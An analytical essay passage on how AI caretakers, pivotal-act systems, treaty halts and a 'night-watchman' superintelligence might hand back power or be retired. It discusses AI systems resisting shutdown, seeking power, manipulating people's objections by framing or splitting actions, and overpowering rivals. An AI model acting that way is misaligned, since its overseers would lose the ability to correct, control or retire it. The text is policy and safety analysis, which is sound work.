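The proposal makes sense only if people could build a safe Nanny well before they could build a safe superintelligence. In the LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov thought the Nanny looked even harder to build, because the usual difficulties apply about as strongly and its makers also want it to carry out one particular wish. TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg report a similar claim by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, that making a Nanny safe would mean solving most or all of the problems of making a friendly superintelligence. If they are right, anyone able to build a safe Nanny would have little need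 for it.

Goertzel had already heard the argument that a Nanny is harder to build than a self-improving system, and found it wholly implausible. A self-improving system has to keep its goals as it repeatedly rewrites itself, and nobody can be sure how something far more intelligent than its makers will behave. Since the Nanny doesn't rewrite itself in this way, he considers it "merely" a very large and difficult engineering project.

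He is right that the Nanny avoids one of the two big difficulties, keeping goals stable through repeated self-improvement, but it doesn't avoid the other, which is specifying the goals. Jimrandomh thought that limiting an AI's intelligence was a good safeguard for a short period of testing, but that a limited AI in full control of the world would have most of the same problems as an unlimited one. Its goals might drift even if nobody touched them, because the world changes and so do the definitions the system uses to interpret it. A Nanny with orders to abolish involuntary death would eventually have to decide whether deleting one of Goertzel's copies counts as a death, and nothing on the list would settle the question.

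The rule about majority opposition is a small version of CEV, because the Nanny has to estimate what people would think if they knew more. Jimrandomh pointed out several loopholes in the rule. Whether people object to an action depends heavily on how it is presented, which the Nanny could influence. Some actions are too complicated for people to understand, and the Nanny could divide an objectionable action into harmless-looking pieces. The order to be open-minded has a different problem, because a system that accepts corrections to its goals may also accept changes that make them worse. Jimrandomh suggested that the Nanny should listen only to a small group of exceptionally good and trustworthy thinkers, if they could stay sane and keep their values over very long lives.

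Goertzel concedes much of this. He accepts that the Nanny might misunderstand the order to be open-minded and then misread all its other orders with a closed mind. Another objection is that somebody might notice a fatal flaw shortly after the launch, when nobody could undo it, and his whole answer is "Oops". He argues that the Nanny only has to be better than the alternatives. That is a fair standard, but the Nanny meets it only if it is much easier to get right than a superintelligence, which is the point in dispute.

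He is more confident because he expected the first AGIs to have explicit lists of goals, as OpenCog was meant to have, so that turning one into a Nanny would largely be a matter of writing the right list. He allowed that this could be much harder with an AI that imitated the human brain and was only weakly understood by its designers. Today's large language models are closer to this harder case, because they learn their behaviour from training and have no list of goals that anyone can edit.

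It is also unclear whether a Nanny would obey the order to leave. Goertzel sees no reason why it should turn into a dictator, because the idea that power corrupts describes human psychology, not minds in general. Steve Omohundro argues that almost any advanced AI will seek resources and power, but Goertzel replies that this mainly concerns systems competing with rivals of similar strength, which the Nanny would not have. As Sotala and Yampolskiy present it, though, the argument applies even without rivals. Like the robot sent for coffee, the Nanny can do its jobs only while it stays on, so its orders about disease, death and shortages give it reasons to stay in charge, unless its makers gave the order to leave more weight than all of those orders.

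In their survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy say that the Nanny would need precisely specified goals to stop other AGIs without harming people, and that it is unclear how much easier these goals would be to define than those of a less constrained system. They think the idea has promise but are unsure whether it could work, and they leave it out of their final recommendations.

### Eight generations

At 25 years to a generation, about eight generations would grow up under the Nanny before its term ended. Normally, no one alive at the end would remember any other arrangement. But the Nanny would also be instructed to abolish involuntary death, and if it succeeded, many of the people who installed it would still be alive. They could tell the others what life was like without a Nanny, though after 200 years they would be out of practice at running the world themselves.

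Jimrandomh expected most people to come to trust the Nanny so much that they would object to nothing it did, so the majority rule would no longer restrain it. That trust could also obstruct its departure, because people who had been healthy and well supplied for 200 years might strongly oppose replacing it with a more intelligent machine they did not know. The majority rule would then forbid the handover that the mandate requires, and Goertzel does not say which of the two should take priority.

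Richard Kennaway, in the same discussion, compared the Nanny to emergency measures that governments never repeal. Robert Peel introduced Britain's present income tax in 1842 as a temporary measure. It expires every year, but Parliament keeps renewing it, and it has now lasted 184 years, nearly the Nanny's whole term. The comparison fits slightly less well for a machine with the end date built into its goals, since ending it wouldn't require a vote. But it applies very well to Goertzel's suggestion that people might launch the Nanny again if they weren't ready.

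Goertzel's comparison of the Nanny to government also suggests that it would stay past its term. He considers government offensive but made necessary by human nature, and people have not outgrown it in thousands of years. He offers the 200 years as time for humanity to grow up, but people usually grow up by doing things without a nanny.

### Caretakers with less intelligence

Turchin (2018), in *Narrow AI Nanny*, agrees that the world needs a caretaker but objects that Goertzel's is superintelligent, which brings back all the problems of controlling a superintelligence. He states the difficulty as a contradiction: "AGI must exist and non-exist simultaneously", since only powerful AI can police the world well enough to prevent dangerous AI. He considers three possible solutions, in which the AI is an extension of a human mind with no will of its own, derives from a human being, or lacks general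 intelligence and gets its power from enormous amounts of data.

The paper pursues the last of these. The intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, most probably the American National Security Agency or a Chinese equivalent, uses narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over every other state. It might, for instance, break all their codes and find out where they keep their nuclear weapons. Turchin thinks such an advantage might last no more than a year. The service uses this advantage to force the other states to accept inspections, then sets up an "AI police", a worldwide surveillance system that predicts who might build a dangerous AI and stops them in advance. His model is the British effort to break German codes in the Second World War. The codebreakers could tell they had the advantage because the Germans did not switch to harder codes.

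He hopes that the takeover could be almost peaceful but accepts that the superpower might have to demonstrate that it can disarm its enemies. He calls the plan "dangerous but realistic", and the dangers he lists include a mafia state and officials who use the system for their own benefit. Mark Walker, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy cite, argues that ordinary people will widely sabotage any mass surveillance that violates their privacy too much.

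Turchin's AI police would be easier to align than Goertzel's Nanny because the machines have no broad aims of their own, but this also means they have no aim of withdrawing. They stop when the government running them decides to stop them, so Kennaway's remark about temporary measures fully applies to them. If the government did give them up, power would at least return to people, although other states might get little of it.

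In *First human upload as AI Nanny*, Turchin explores a caretaker derived from a person, ideally an upload, which is a computer copy of a human mind. He argues that it would be less risky because it would be more like humans. Since uploading technology lags behind, he proposes using a working model of a human mind instead, or a group of people assisted by narrow AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy similarly suggest that a team of uploads, running much faster than ordinary people, could do years of safety research in a short time. They caution that the team might gain tremendous power and would have to be extremely trustworthy.

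A human caretaker would understand people better than a machine that follows a list of seven orders. But Goertzel assumed that power corrupts only human minds, and if he was right, a caretaker with a human mind would be the most likely to refuse to leave.

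## The pivotal act, one intervention to stop dangerous AI, and what follows it

Unlike a caretaker, which has to govern for a long time before it leaves, a system built for a pivotal act has one task and could in principle leave the same week. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) looked for the easiest thing an early AI could do that would stop later AIs from destroying the world, so that people could take their time over harder projects such as CEV.

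### What counts as pivotal

Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Yudkowsky made the definition this demanding to exclude easy projects that researchers are tempted to justify by roundabout arguments, such as that a paper on robotic cars and unemployment might, through several steps, make an arms race less likely. Such a paper doesn't count, and neither does curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis, because afterwards somebody can still build a machine that kills everyone.

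The entry compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which the red aces are good superintelligences and the black aces are bad ones. The dealing goes on until an ace comes up. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but not pivotal, whereas one that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be. A joker that kept any ace from ever appearing would matter enormously, though it might not be good. (A permanent ban on superintelligence would be a joker of this kind.)

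One of the entry's candidates is a limited AI that copies fifty researchers into computers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. They might still fail to solve alignment, but they wouldn't be rushed. Another candidate, preventing all hostile superintelligences, is the one people usually argue about.

The stock example of a pivotal act is a placeholder. An entry on Issa Rice's wiki, also called *Pivotal act*, gives its wording: "Build self-replicating open-air nanosystems and use them (only) to melt all GPUs." GPUs are graphics chips, and the nanosystems would be swarms of microscopic machines. Yudkowsky says he uses this example because it is unrealistic. Any pivotal act sounds outrageous, he says, and when someone is shocked by this one, he can explain why nobody would do it. He says that steering such machines safely through the open air all over the Earth is a much harder alignment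 problem than the one posed by the easiest act he can see, but he did not name that act. A sceptic in a later discussion said that outsiders who have never seen a workable plan must allow that its believers may be deluding themselves.

MIRI (2017), in an appeal to donors, explained where the act fits by reasoning backwards from a good outcome. People need time to reflect before they settle the long-run future, and this time, which MIRI calls the stable period, can't begin until the acute risk period ends. Ending it takes some new technology, and the likeliest way to get that in time is an AI that automates a small set of science and engineering tasks. *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, a follow-up, explained that this was MIRI's picture of how things would most plausibly go if they went well, not an organisational plan, and that MIRI was not trying to build such an AI itself.

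The urgency comes from competition between AI projects. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) expects that two years after the leading project is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He allows that ordinary science might solve alignment with 100 years and unlimited retries, so an act that delayed dangerous AI by decades would be very valuable.

### The least capable system that would do

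Arbital's *Minimality principle* argues that because a slightly more powerful AI is slightly more dangerous, the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that stops the next few AGIs from destroying the world six months later. Yudkowsky measures the danger by the kind of thinking the plan requires. A plan that involves melting metal may be safer than one that involves persuading a president, because an AI that can design a furnace need not understand people. The programmers should also limit dangerous kinds of thinking within the AI. If it is risky for the AI to look for strategies in every field at once, most of its work should stay within one field, and wider searches should be rare and need human approval.

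*Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* explains that "minimal aligned AGI" means a system with as few abilities as the job needs, whose developers do everything they can for safety. Some readers had taken it to mean an AI with the minimum of alignment. The piece adds that a good design should fail safely even if the system turns out much cleverer than expected, so keeping it short of hardware is a poor safeguard. It is better to build a system that doesn't look for solutions to problems nobody has given it. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Limited AGI*, sees two obstacles to limiting an AI this way. The designers would have to suppress the pursuit of power everywhere in the system, and Omohundro expects almost any advanced AI to pursue power. An AI with general abilities can also often work out for itself the particular ability they tried to leave out.

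A task-directed AGI performs limited jobs on request, whereas a Sovereign pursues long-term goals on its own, as a CEV system would. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* argues that the first kind might be easier to make safe because it can ask its users questions while it works, it needs only enough power for the job, and "cure cancer, and don't kill the patients" is easier to explain than everything people value. Yudkowsky thought this might make the problem extremely hard rather than impossible.

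In the discussion under the entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that it would gain much. He argued that a system that must ask people about every medium-term or long-term decision would soon be hopelessly slow, and that it couldn't carry out instructions safely without predicting what people would object to, which is most of what a more independent system does. Yudkowsky replied that a cautious AI could make a burrito without knowing what humanity would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making. He thought it more than 50% likely that a Sovereign is a lot harder to build, but allowed that it might be only 1% harder if nearly all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do anything specific. Christiano's point about speed matters much less for a single act, which requires only a few decisions from the users, than for a system that stays to manage the stable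 period.

A limited job must also be one that the system can finish. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* illustrates the difficulty with the Disney cartoon in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broomstick to fill a cauldron and it floods the workshop. Suppose instead that the broomstick scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by one o'clock and 0 otherwise, and that it always chooses the action with the highest expected score. When the cauldron looks full, the broomstick might be only 99.99% sure that it is, since its camera could be faulty. Another bucket might make it 99.991% sure, so it fetches one, and then another. The deadline and the maximum score do not prevent this, because the broomstick never becomes completely certain.

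Yudkowsky's remedy is to have the AI accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success and stop looking for a better one. This rule would not stop the AI from flooding the workshop along the way or destroying the world after finishing the task. The designers would have to limit side effects separately and check that no part of the machine has an endless task, such as using as little memory as possible.

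The same thing could happen with the GPUs. An AI that wants to make it as likely as possible that no large cluster of chips exists will never be quite sure that it has found them all, so it would keep searching and resist being switched off. Whether it withdraws depends on how its makers phrased the task.

### Finishing the job and switching off

Yudkowsky's definition of a pivotal act does not require the system to shut down afterwards. MIRI's 2017 account describes the end of the acute risk period and then the stable period without mentioning what happens to the system. Arbital says that, in the nice case, the act prevents hostile superintelligences only temporarily, but this refers to the act's effects rather than to the system itself.

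A task-directed system follows a series of orders, so when it finishes one it waits for the next. After the pivotal act, its operators still have a working machine that has just overpowered every rival. Arbital calls this danger moral hazard. People face the temptation of a Sovereign mainly while they are building it, but the users of a task-directed system face it for as long as they have the system. Without a further rule, the system at best goes dormant after the act, and it leaves when its operators decide they no longer want it.

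MIRI discussed stopping the system, but never as the last step. Yudkowsky criticizes the broomstick for lacking a shutdown button that it would itself want to keep, which implies that operators should at least be able to switch their system off. In the comments under *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, the author lists MIRI's conditions for a project with trustworthy command. One is that the non-technical leaders will not object if the technical leaders need to delete the code or abort the project. This condition covers a project that is going wrong, and MIRI proposed nothing similar for one that has succeeded.

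Yudkowsky's placeholder act would leave a limit on computing in force even if the AI itself were gone. He would count nanomachines as pivotal if they melted the GPU farms and then prevented anyone from connecting more than one GPU. He says this would suspend AGI development "indefinitely pending an unlock", so somebody has to be able to unlock it. If the AI deletes itself and its operators lose the key, nobody can lift the suspension. If the operators keep the key, they decide when everyone else may resume AI research, which is a large share of the power that withdrawal was meant to give up.

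### The case against planning one

In 2022 Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued against the view that a team with a safe AGI should use it to shut down every other project by force. The first of his two objections was that people ignored the years before the act. He argued that rival laboratories and governments would notice any project capable of such an act and be frightened by its intentions. Even if the act never took place, they might race harder, stop sharing safety research or try to stop the project.

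Critch also argued that although someone has to keep dangerous AI from being built, it doesn't follow that the first developers must do it themselves. Long before it has an AGI, a company will probably develop other surprising abilities, which it can demonstrate to neutral, influential outsiders who had not believed them possible. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation. Critch wanted humanity to develop tools for destroying hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, to stop an AI that had escaped or a country that was developing one recklessly. But he objected to AI companies planning such destruction.

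John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied with the example of gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Governments had plenty of ideas for regulating it and had seen frightening demonstrations, but they had not banned it. Wentworth expected AI to be harder to ban, because the danger of a plague is easier to understand and people hope to make fortunes from AI. He thought one group acting alone was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed than all the major governments together, and that this outweighed all of Critch's concerns. Yudkowsky replied more rudely, calling Critch's plan for hardware-destroying tools obviously impossible in real life and telling him to get gain-of-function research banned first.

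Wentworth's example is a good one, but he only asserts his estimate, and another participant complained that nobody had worked out how the considerations balance. The estimate also covers the chance that anyone carries out the act, including groups whose AI is not aligned, which would be disastrous. Another commenter suggested a norm that well-meaning people should not set out to perform a pivotal act, but should take the opportunity if they find themselves with an AI capable of it. He saw that someone might act without being sure of their system, and asked whether teams would be biased in judging this. They probably would, and if several teams judge their own systems, the one that acts is likely to be the most optimistic.

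Critics also objected to the term itself. In the discussion under *Pivotal acts means something specific*, one wrote that the term draws an artificial line between pivotal actions and all others, and that it encourages people to think up heroic deeds, which is mostly not how people make complicated systems safer.

Seth Herd's argument that things go badly without a pivotal act is harder for Critch to answer. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd expects the first AGIs to obey orders and improve gradually. If nobody stops others from building them, more and more people will own an AI that can hide, improve itself and prepare an attack. Whoever strikes first probably wins, and the most ruthless owner is the most willing to strike. A commenter saw a contradiction, because if the first strike wins, a pivotal act must be fairly easy. Herd answered that an act can succeed and still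 be bloody, so decent people will put it off, and it gets bloodier the longer they wait.

Herd hopes that the first people to talk with a superhuman AI will understand the danger, declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits broadly and use their AI to enforce the moratorium with as little force as possible. He did not conclude that a company should act alone. Other writers have looked for versions of the pivotal act that are legal or based on agreement, such as the night-watchman superintelligence.

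### Rebuilt factories and hostile governments

Even people who accept the case for acting alone face a practical objection. In the debate with Critch, one participant asked what the team should do after melting the GPUs. He argued that every government would treat the team as an enemy and destroy it unless it could defend itself. Countries would then rebuild the chip factories and carry on, in a more hostile world with stronger reasons to race. The team would therefore need an AI able to defeat every army, and would probably have to become a government itself to stop society from collapsing. He doubted that such an AI would be much easier to build than a completely friendly one, although the plan's main attraction is that it needs something easier.

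The person replying said that melting the GPUs once would not be a pivotal act, because a pivotal act has to prevent new GPUs from being made. They suggested nanomachines that are very hard to get rid of, or propaganda good enough that governments never become angry. The objector answered that an AI able to manage public opinion worldwide is already ruling, and that people would find ways around the nanomachines' definition of a GPU. Chip designers could study which features the nanomachines attack and disguise their next product accordingly, and an AI that had deleted itself could not revise the definition.

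Yudkowsky accepted part of the objection. He said that part of the difficulty of any pivotal act is keeping things from falling apart immediately afterwards, and that he saw no realistic way for a project to get into a position to carry one out, even with alignment solved. The nearest he could imagine was Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, making an emergency pact with Singapore. His questioner doubted that Singapore could hold on to the AI, because larger states would be tempted to seize it and Singapore would be under great pressure after destroying a lot of other people's property.

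Another critic, writing as an engineer, thought that such an act would also take much longer than its supporters imagine. The computer worm Stuxnet attacked a single type of machine in Iran, and its makers knew that machine's exact design. It apparently took two states to build, and it destroyed perhaps 10% of the centrifuges. A pivotal act has to reach every target, including spare chips unplugged in a storeroom. Nanomachines, he argued, would need new factories, parts with delivery times of 12 to 15 weeks, and months or years of trial and error, because design is less than 1% of the work of making something. He granted that a superintelligence might eventually take over the world, but thought competitors would have plenty of time to notice.

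He may underestimate how much time a far better designer could save, since he extrapolates from human projects. But if he is even half right, the system would have to run for years before it acted, among people who want to steal it. Its makers would have had it for nearly as long as they would have some caretakers, so the promise that it would leave quickly would be worth less.

### When leaving beats staying

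Whether the system should leave depends on how long its act lasts and how long people need to secure lasting protection. A simple calculation with invented values illustrates this. Suppose the act blocks all rivals for T years and people have lasting protection in year R. If the system leaves straight after the act, each year between T and R brings a chance h of catastrophe, so the chance of survival is (1 − h)^(R − T) when R is greater than T, and 100% otherwise. If the system stays and renews the block, that danger disappears, but each year until R brings a chance f that the system itself fails disastrously, so the chance of survival is (1 − f)^R.

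With h = 5% and T = 20, the results are as follows. The column for no act uses (1 − h)^R.

| Year of lasting protection (R) | Nobody acts | The system acts and leaves | It stays, f = 1% | It stays, f = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 100% | 82% | 67% |
| 30 | 21% | 60% | 74% | 55% |
| 40 | 13% | 36% | 67% | 45% |
| 60 | 5% | 13% | 55% | 30% |

Leaving is better when people need only a little longer than the block lasts. At f = 1% it is better if R is below about 25 years, and at f = 2% if R is below about 33. Roughly, leaving is better when f is greater than h × (1 − T/R). The two options are equal at a yearly failure rate of about 1.7% for R = 30 and about 3.4% for R = 60. As R grows, T/R approaches zero and the choice depends on whether the machine or the unprotected world is more dangerous per year.

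A third option is to leave later. If the system can renew the full 20-year block on its way out, it needs to stay only until 20 years before lasting protection arrives. With R = 30 it stays for 10 years, and survival is (1 − f)^10, about 90% at f = 1% and 82% at f = 2%. Both figures are much better than those for leaving at once or staying throughout. If f is smaller than h, each extra year of staying replaces a dangerous year with a less dangerous one, until the block covers all the years that remain. If f is larger than h, the system should leave immediately. Leaving later requires knowing R about 20 years in advance, and people are bad at predicting when they will solve a scientific problem.

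The biggest omission is the risk of the act itself. If the act has a chance a of ending in disaster, every figure for a system that acts must be multiplied by 1 − a. This affects staying and leaving equally, so it doesn't change whether the system should leave, but it does change whether anyone should act. If R is at least T, leaving at once beats doing nothing as long as a is less than 1 − (1 − h)^T. That limit is 64% at h = 5%, so a team that believed these numbers would go ahead even with an AI it considered more likely than not to kill everyone. At h = 1% the limit drops to 18%. A team's willingness to risk everyone's lives therefore depends mostly on its guess about h, and the people who want to act are the ones with the highest guesses. Critch's complaint fits the same formula, because a project that frightens its rivals may raise h before it acts.

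In the model, h also stays fixed after the act, which is doubtful given the argument about hostile governments. Rulers who had just lost their chips might build AI secretly and hastily, and the yearly danger could be well above 5% when the block ended. It could also be lower, if the act convinced everyone the threat was real. R probably depends on what the system does too. Researchers without GPUs would learn more slowly how to make AI safe, while a system that stayed could help them. Thomas Cederborg argued in 2024 that shutting down all competing projects may not buy much time, because pressure inside the winning project remains. If its leaders fear losing their position, they may launch a Sovereign long before year T.

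Finally, the model measures only survival, so a world ruled forever by the operators of a task-directed system counts as a success unless f includes the chance that they become tyrants.

### A halt by treaty

MIRI now works to end the danger without a superintelligence. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research, and that one of MIRI's aims was to make an agreement between the major governments more likely. In its December appeal to donors, MIRI (2025) says that the world needs to stop the race to superintelligence and that this will take international coordination. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, made the same case to the public in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A review in Lawfare, a law and national security publication, calls their proposal to suspend all efforts to make machines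 think drastic and says it is the defining feature of their outlook.

Three years earlier, Yudkowsky had written that people can't simply decide not to build AGI, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. MIRI's governance team has since tried to show how governments could control both the GPUs and the research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, was presented at a 2026 conference and proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would forbid any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and would license and monitor runs above 10^22. Training some recent models, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24, already took more operations than the upper limit allows.

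To enforce this, the coalition would find the world's AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Better algorithms let people do more with the same chips, so the agreement would also ban some kinds of AI research and let members change the thresholds later. The agreement would stop progress before anyone had an AGI able to automate AI research, so nobody could legally build the AI that a pivotal act requires.

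The paper's estimates for weaker measures are in effect values of T. If the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pact between the United States and China might last a couple of years if they didn't enforce it elsewhere. Only a worldwide agreement could last the decades that Scher and colleagues think alignment may need.

The invented numbers also allow a rough comparison between a treaty and the pivotal act. Suppose an imperfect treaty only halves the yearly danger, from 5% to 2.5%. Humanity then has a 47% chance of surviving 30 years, against 60% with a system that acts perfectly and leaves. But if the act has more than about a 22% chance of ending in disaster, the treaty is the better choice. The treaty can also start without new technology, and inspectors who miss a laboratory one year can still find it the next.

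Scher and colleagues list the drawbacks of the agreement. People would lose the benefits of more advanced AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and governments could abuse the new powers, though less than they might if the race continued. They also admit that the political will does not yet exist and that changes in how developers build AI could make the agreement less effective. If Wentworth's argument from gain-of-function research is right, that will may never exist. Herd's moratorium would need less cooperation because an AI would enforce it, but that again raises the question of when the AI would withdraw.

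The halt would end once developers can build superintelligence safely. The states on the agreement's executive council, at first the United States and China, would have to judge when that is. Each would still have its chips and researchers, so if only one thought superintelligence could be built safely, it could withdraw from the agreement and start building it.

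## The night-watchman superintelligence, a peacekeeper that can be retired by agreement

A treaty that halts AI protects people only while every major power stays in it. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (July 2025), AI alignment researcher Eric Neyman suggested that the powers should instead use a treaty to build an artificial superintelligence (ASI) together, give it the single job of keeping the peace, and agree beforehand how they could retire it. He later learned that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had been thinking about a very similar plan, under almost the same name, in 2022.

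Neyman assumes that researchers have basically solved alignment, and that the world goes from people making most decisions to superintelligence within a year or two. He still expects this period to be frightening. If many people have powerful AI, a small group could release an engineered plague. If one country has by far the most powerful AI, its rivals might start a nuclear war to avoid falling under its control. He pictures a treaty between the United States and China, centred on the watchman, that averts an AI race. The two countries would first agree on a written list of the watchman's duties, then observe its training closely enough to be sure that nobody had built in a back door. He doesn't know whether that much openness is possible, but thinks it reasonable to hope for about half of it.

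### A minimal state for the whole world

The name comes from political philosophy. In *Side constraints*, a passage from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick describes the night-watchman state as one that protects all its citizens against violence, theft and fraud, enforces contracts, and does little else. He contrasts it with an "ultraminimal" state, which forbids everyone else to use force except in immediate self-defence but protects only those who pay for protection. The ultraminimal state becomes a night-watchman state if it adds tax-funded vouchers for protection.

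Nozick's contrast also matters when Neyman applies the idea to countries. A system could stop every country from fighting but defend only the signatories. Neyman's system seems to guard every country, so somebody has to pay to protect those that contribute nothing. He suggests that the founding powers might supply its forces at first, and that it could later earn money in the world economy to pay for its own improvement. This would make the system harder to retire, because nobody could end it by refusing to fund it, as parliaments can with a military force.

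### What the watchman does

The watchman's main duty is to stop large-scale aggression and catastrophe, such as invasions, genocides and the release of engineered viruses. It leaves ordinary murders to national police. If Russia prepares to invade Poland, the watchman tells Russia that it has noticed and that the invasion will fail. If Russia goes ahead, the watchman destroys Russia's weapons without injuring anyone. Neyman expects warnings to be enough to deter attacks. He accepts that China might join only if the treaty made an exception for Taiwan, which he would find sad but perhaps necessary.

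Stopping bioterrorists requires surveillance, since a virus in a garage is much harder to see than an army. Neyman wants as little surveillance as possible and guesses that this won't be very hard. A commenter on the post pointed out that an AI inspector could search a house for pathogens and then erase everything except its report on them, whereas a human inspector couldn't forget the love letters. Someone else replied that people would have no reason to believe the searches were only for pathogens, and that governments would be tempted to use them for other purposes once they had a precedent.

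The greatest threat to the watchman is another superintelligence. It therefore prevents training runs that might produce one, or audits the new system to make sure it won't do anything the watchman would have to stop. The watchman also improves itself so that it can safely let countries go on building better AI.

The watchman also stops premature claims to space. Neyman asks readers to imagine that in 1700 England traded all of its parts of Canada to the other major powers for the whole Milky Way outside the Earth. He thinks the treaty would have no force today, because the powers of 1700 couldn't speak for later people and didn't know what they were giving up. If Singapore bought a share of the galaxy on similar terms and launched probes to settle it, the watchman would stop the probes. One critic thought this duty unnecessary because everyone would ignore such a claim, as most of the world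 ignored the treaty in which Spain and Portugal divided the new lands between them. But that treaty was easy to ignore because neither country could occupy everything it claimed, and self-replicating probes might be able to.

Neyman also gives the watchman the duty of preventing other kinds of lock-in, such as a dictatorship that AI makes permanent. He doesn't explain how. It would presumably have to interfere inside a country, which its peacekeeping mostly avoids. A commenter asked who could intervene if a state began killing an ethnic minority and the minority tried to secede, and whether Chinese police officers sent to Taiwan to make arrests would count as an invasion.

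Finally, the watchman prevents underhanded negotiation, such as extortion. The critic who objected to the rule about space also objected to this one. He argued that most negotiation uses some kind of leverage, and he doubted that any major nation would give up invasion as a last resort. He thought these extra duties would make the plan fail. They also complicate the watchman's retirement, because people have to take back or drop each one.

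### Retirement by consensus

Neyman wants the watchman to resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, "except through procedures agreed upon in advance". This resistance, which is usually what designers fear most, has a purpose here. Without it, an aggressor would begin by switching the watchman off, and whoever held the switch would control the strongest force in the world. The drawback is that the watchman would defend a badly written procedure as firmly as a good one.

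He says little about the procedure. He thinks there should probably be a way to amend the watchman's duties or retire it, and that it should be difficult and require a consensus of the world's major powers. He isn't sure how to specify the conditions, but he warns against naming the United States and China, since they may not matter much in 10 or 100 years. He credits Rose Hadshar with a comparison to an important old treaty that still gave great power to the Vatican.

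The United Nations has a milder version of this problem. Article 23 of its Charter still names the Republic of China and the Soviet Union as permanent members of the Security Council, although the People's Republic has held the Chinese seat since 1971 and Russia the Soviet one since 1991. Diplomats worked around the outdated wording, but a superintelligence ordered to allow only the agreed procedure might block such a workaround.

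If the treaty doesn't name the major powers, it has to define them. Military strength is a poor measure once the watchman can defeat every army. Population favours large poor countries, and a country could gain votes by splitting in two. If the measure is economic output, a watchman that traded in the world economy might become one of the largest economies itself and so gain a vote on its own retirement.

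The obvious objection to a consensus rule is that one power can block retirement forever. Suppose each major power is 80% likely to agree in a given round of talks, and each decides independently. Five powers then all agree about 33% of the time, and ten powers about 11%. If agreement from four of the five were enough, the chance would rise to about 74%. Real governments influence and bribe each other, so these figures are only rough illustrations, but they show how much the chance of retirement depends on the number of vetoes.

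Protecting countries that a majority would like to attack is a good argument for vetoes in general, but it works badly for Neyman's version, which gives vetoes only to major powers. Poland and Taiwan depend on the watchman more than the great powers do, and neither is likely to count as a major power. The major powers could agree to retire the watchman over the objections of almost everyone who needed it.

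The opposite rule, under which the watchman retires unless everyone renews it, lets any one power end the protection or demand concessions for continuing it. A compromise might require unanimous agreement to retire the watchman during the first 20 years and a smaller majority after that. People would still decide when to end the protection, unlike under the AI Nanny's fixed term, but the threshold for ending it would fall on a known date.

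Neyman is optimistic about finding terms because the American states compromised over slavery and representation when they wrote the US Constitution. The Constitution also shows how long such terms can last. It barred Congress from banning the slave trade before 1808, and barred any amendment to that clause until then. It also barred depriving any state of its equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent, with no end date, so Wyoming still has as many senators as California.

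The powers must also agree on what counts as consent. A president might vote for retirement after a coup, or because another country's AI had deceived him. Since the watchman has to prevent extortion, it would presumably have to decide whether the vote to dismiss it was free. Neyman offers several ways to settle ambiguities in its rules. A group of people or AIs could act as a court, or the watchman could simulate a panel and follow its decision, or calculate a fair bargain between the powers in proportion to their strength. Simulating a panel or calculating a bargain would make the watchman's retirement depend on its own estimate, as in CEV. For the retirement clause, at least, an outside court seems much better, although someone would still have to appoint it.

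### Giving the powers back in stages

Neyman calls the watchman a transition but doesn't describe any stages. He imagines that countries might form a world government, much as the American states formed the United States, and says the watchman would allow this if nobody coerced anyone. He first planned to write something like a constitution for that government, then decided to leave that to later people with far better AI advisers. He doesn't say whether the world government would command the watchman, replace it, or exist alongside it. He also doesn't say whether retiring the watchman would mean deleting it or leaving it dormant.

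Anyone who wanted to return the superintelligence's powers to people gradually would first have to decide the order. One sensible rule is to start with the powers that would do the least lasting damage if people used them badly.

| Duty that people take back | What happens if they do it badly | Possible place |
|---|---|---|
| Policing negotiations | A country signs an unfair deal and later renegotiates it. | First |
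| Stopping invasions | War returns, though the watchman can still step in. | Second |
| Watching for engineered plagues | One missed plot could kill millions of people. | Third, after long practice |
| Preventing early claims to space and other lock-in | Probes leave that nobody can recall, or a dictatorship becomes permanent. | Fourth |
| Preventing rival superintelligences | A rival could overpower the watchman and cancel every other arrangement. | Last |

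While the watchman can still stop rivals, it can take back anything it has handed over. Once it gives up that power in the last transfer, it may be unable to take back the rest. A phased handback therefore lets people practice using the smaller powers first, but the greatest risk still comes all at once.

The watchman makes this worse by improving itself, because it raises the limit on other AIs each time it does. Countries can then build systems that would have frightened everyone when the treaty began. When the watchman left, several governments might have an AI only a little weaker than it was, and nothing would stop them from racing to build a stronger one.

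Next, someone has to take over the watchman's powers. Returning the duty to stop invasions to national governments would mostly mean allowing war again. An international force could take it over instead, but the great powers would have to supply that force and trust one another with it. The body that takes over the last duty would need to detect and stop any superintelligence project, possibly with a very capable AI of its own. That AI would be another watchman unless its overseers could control it.

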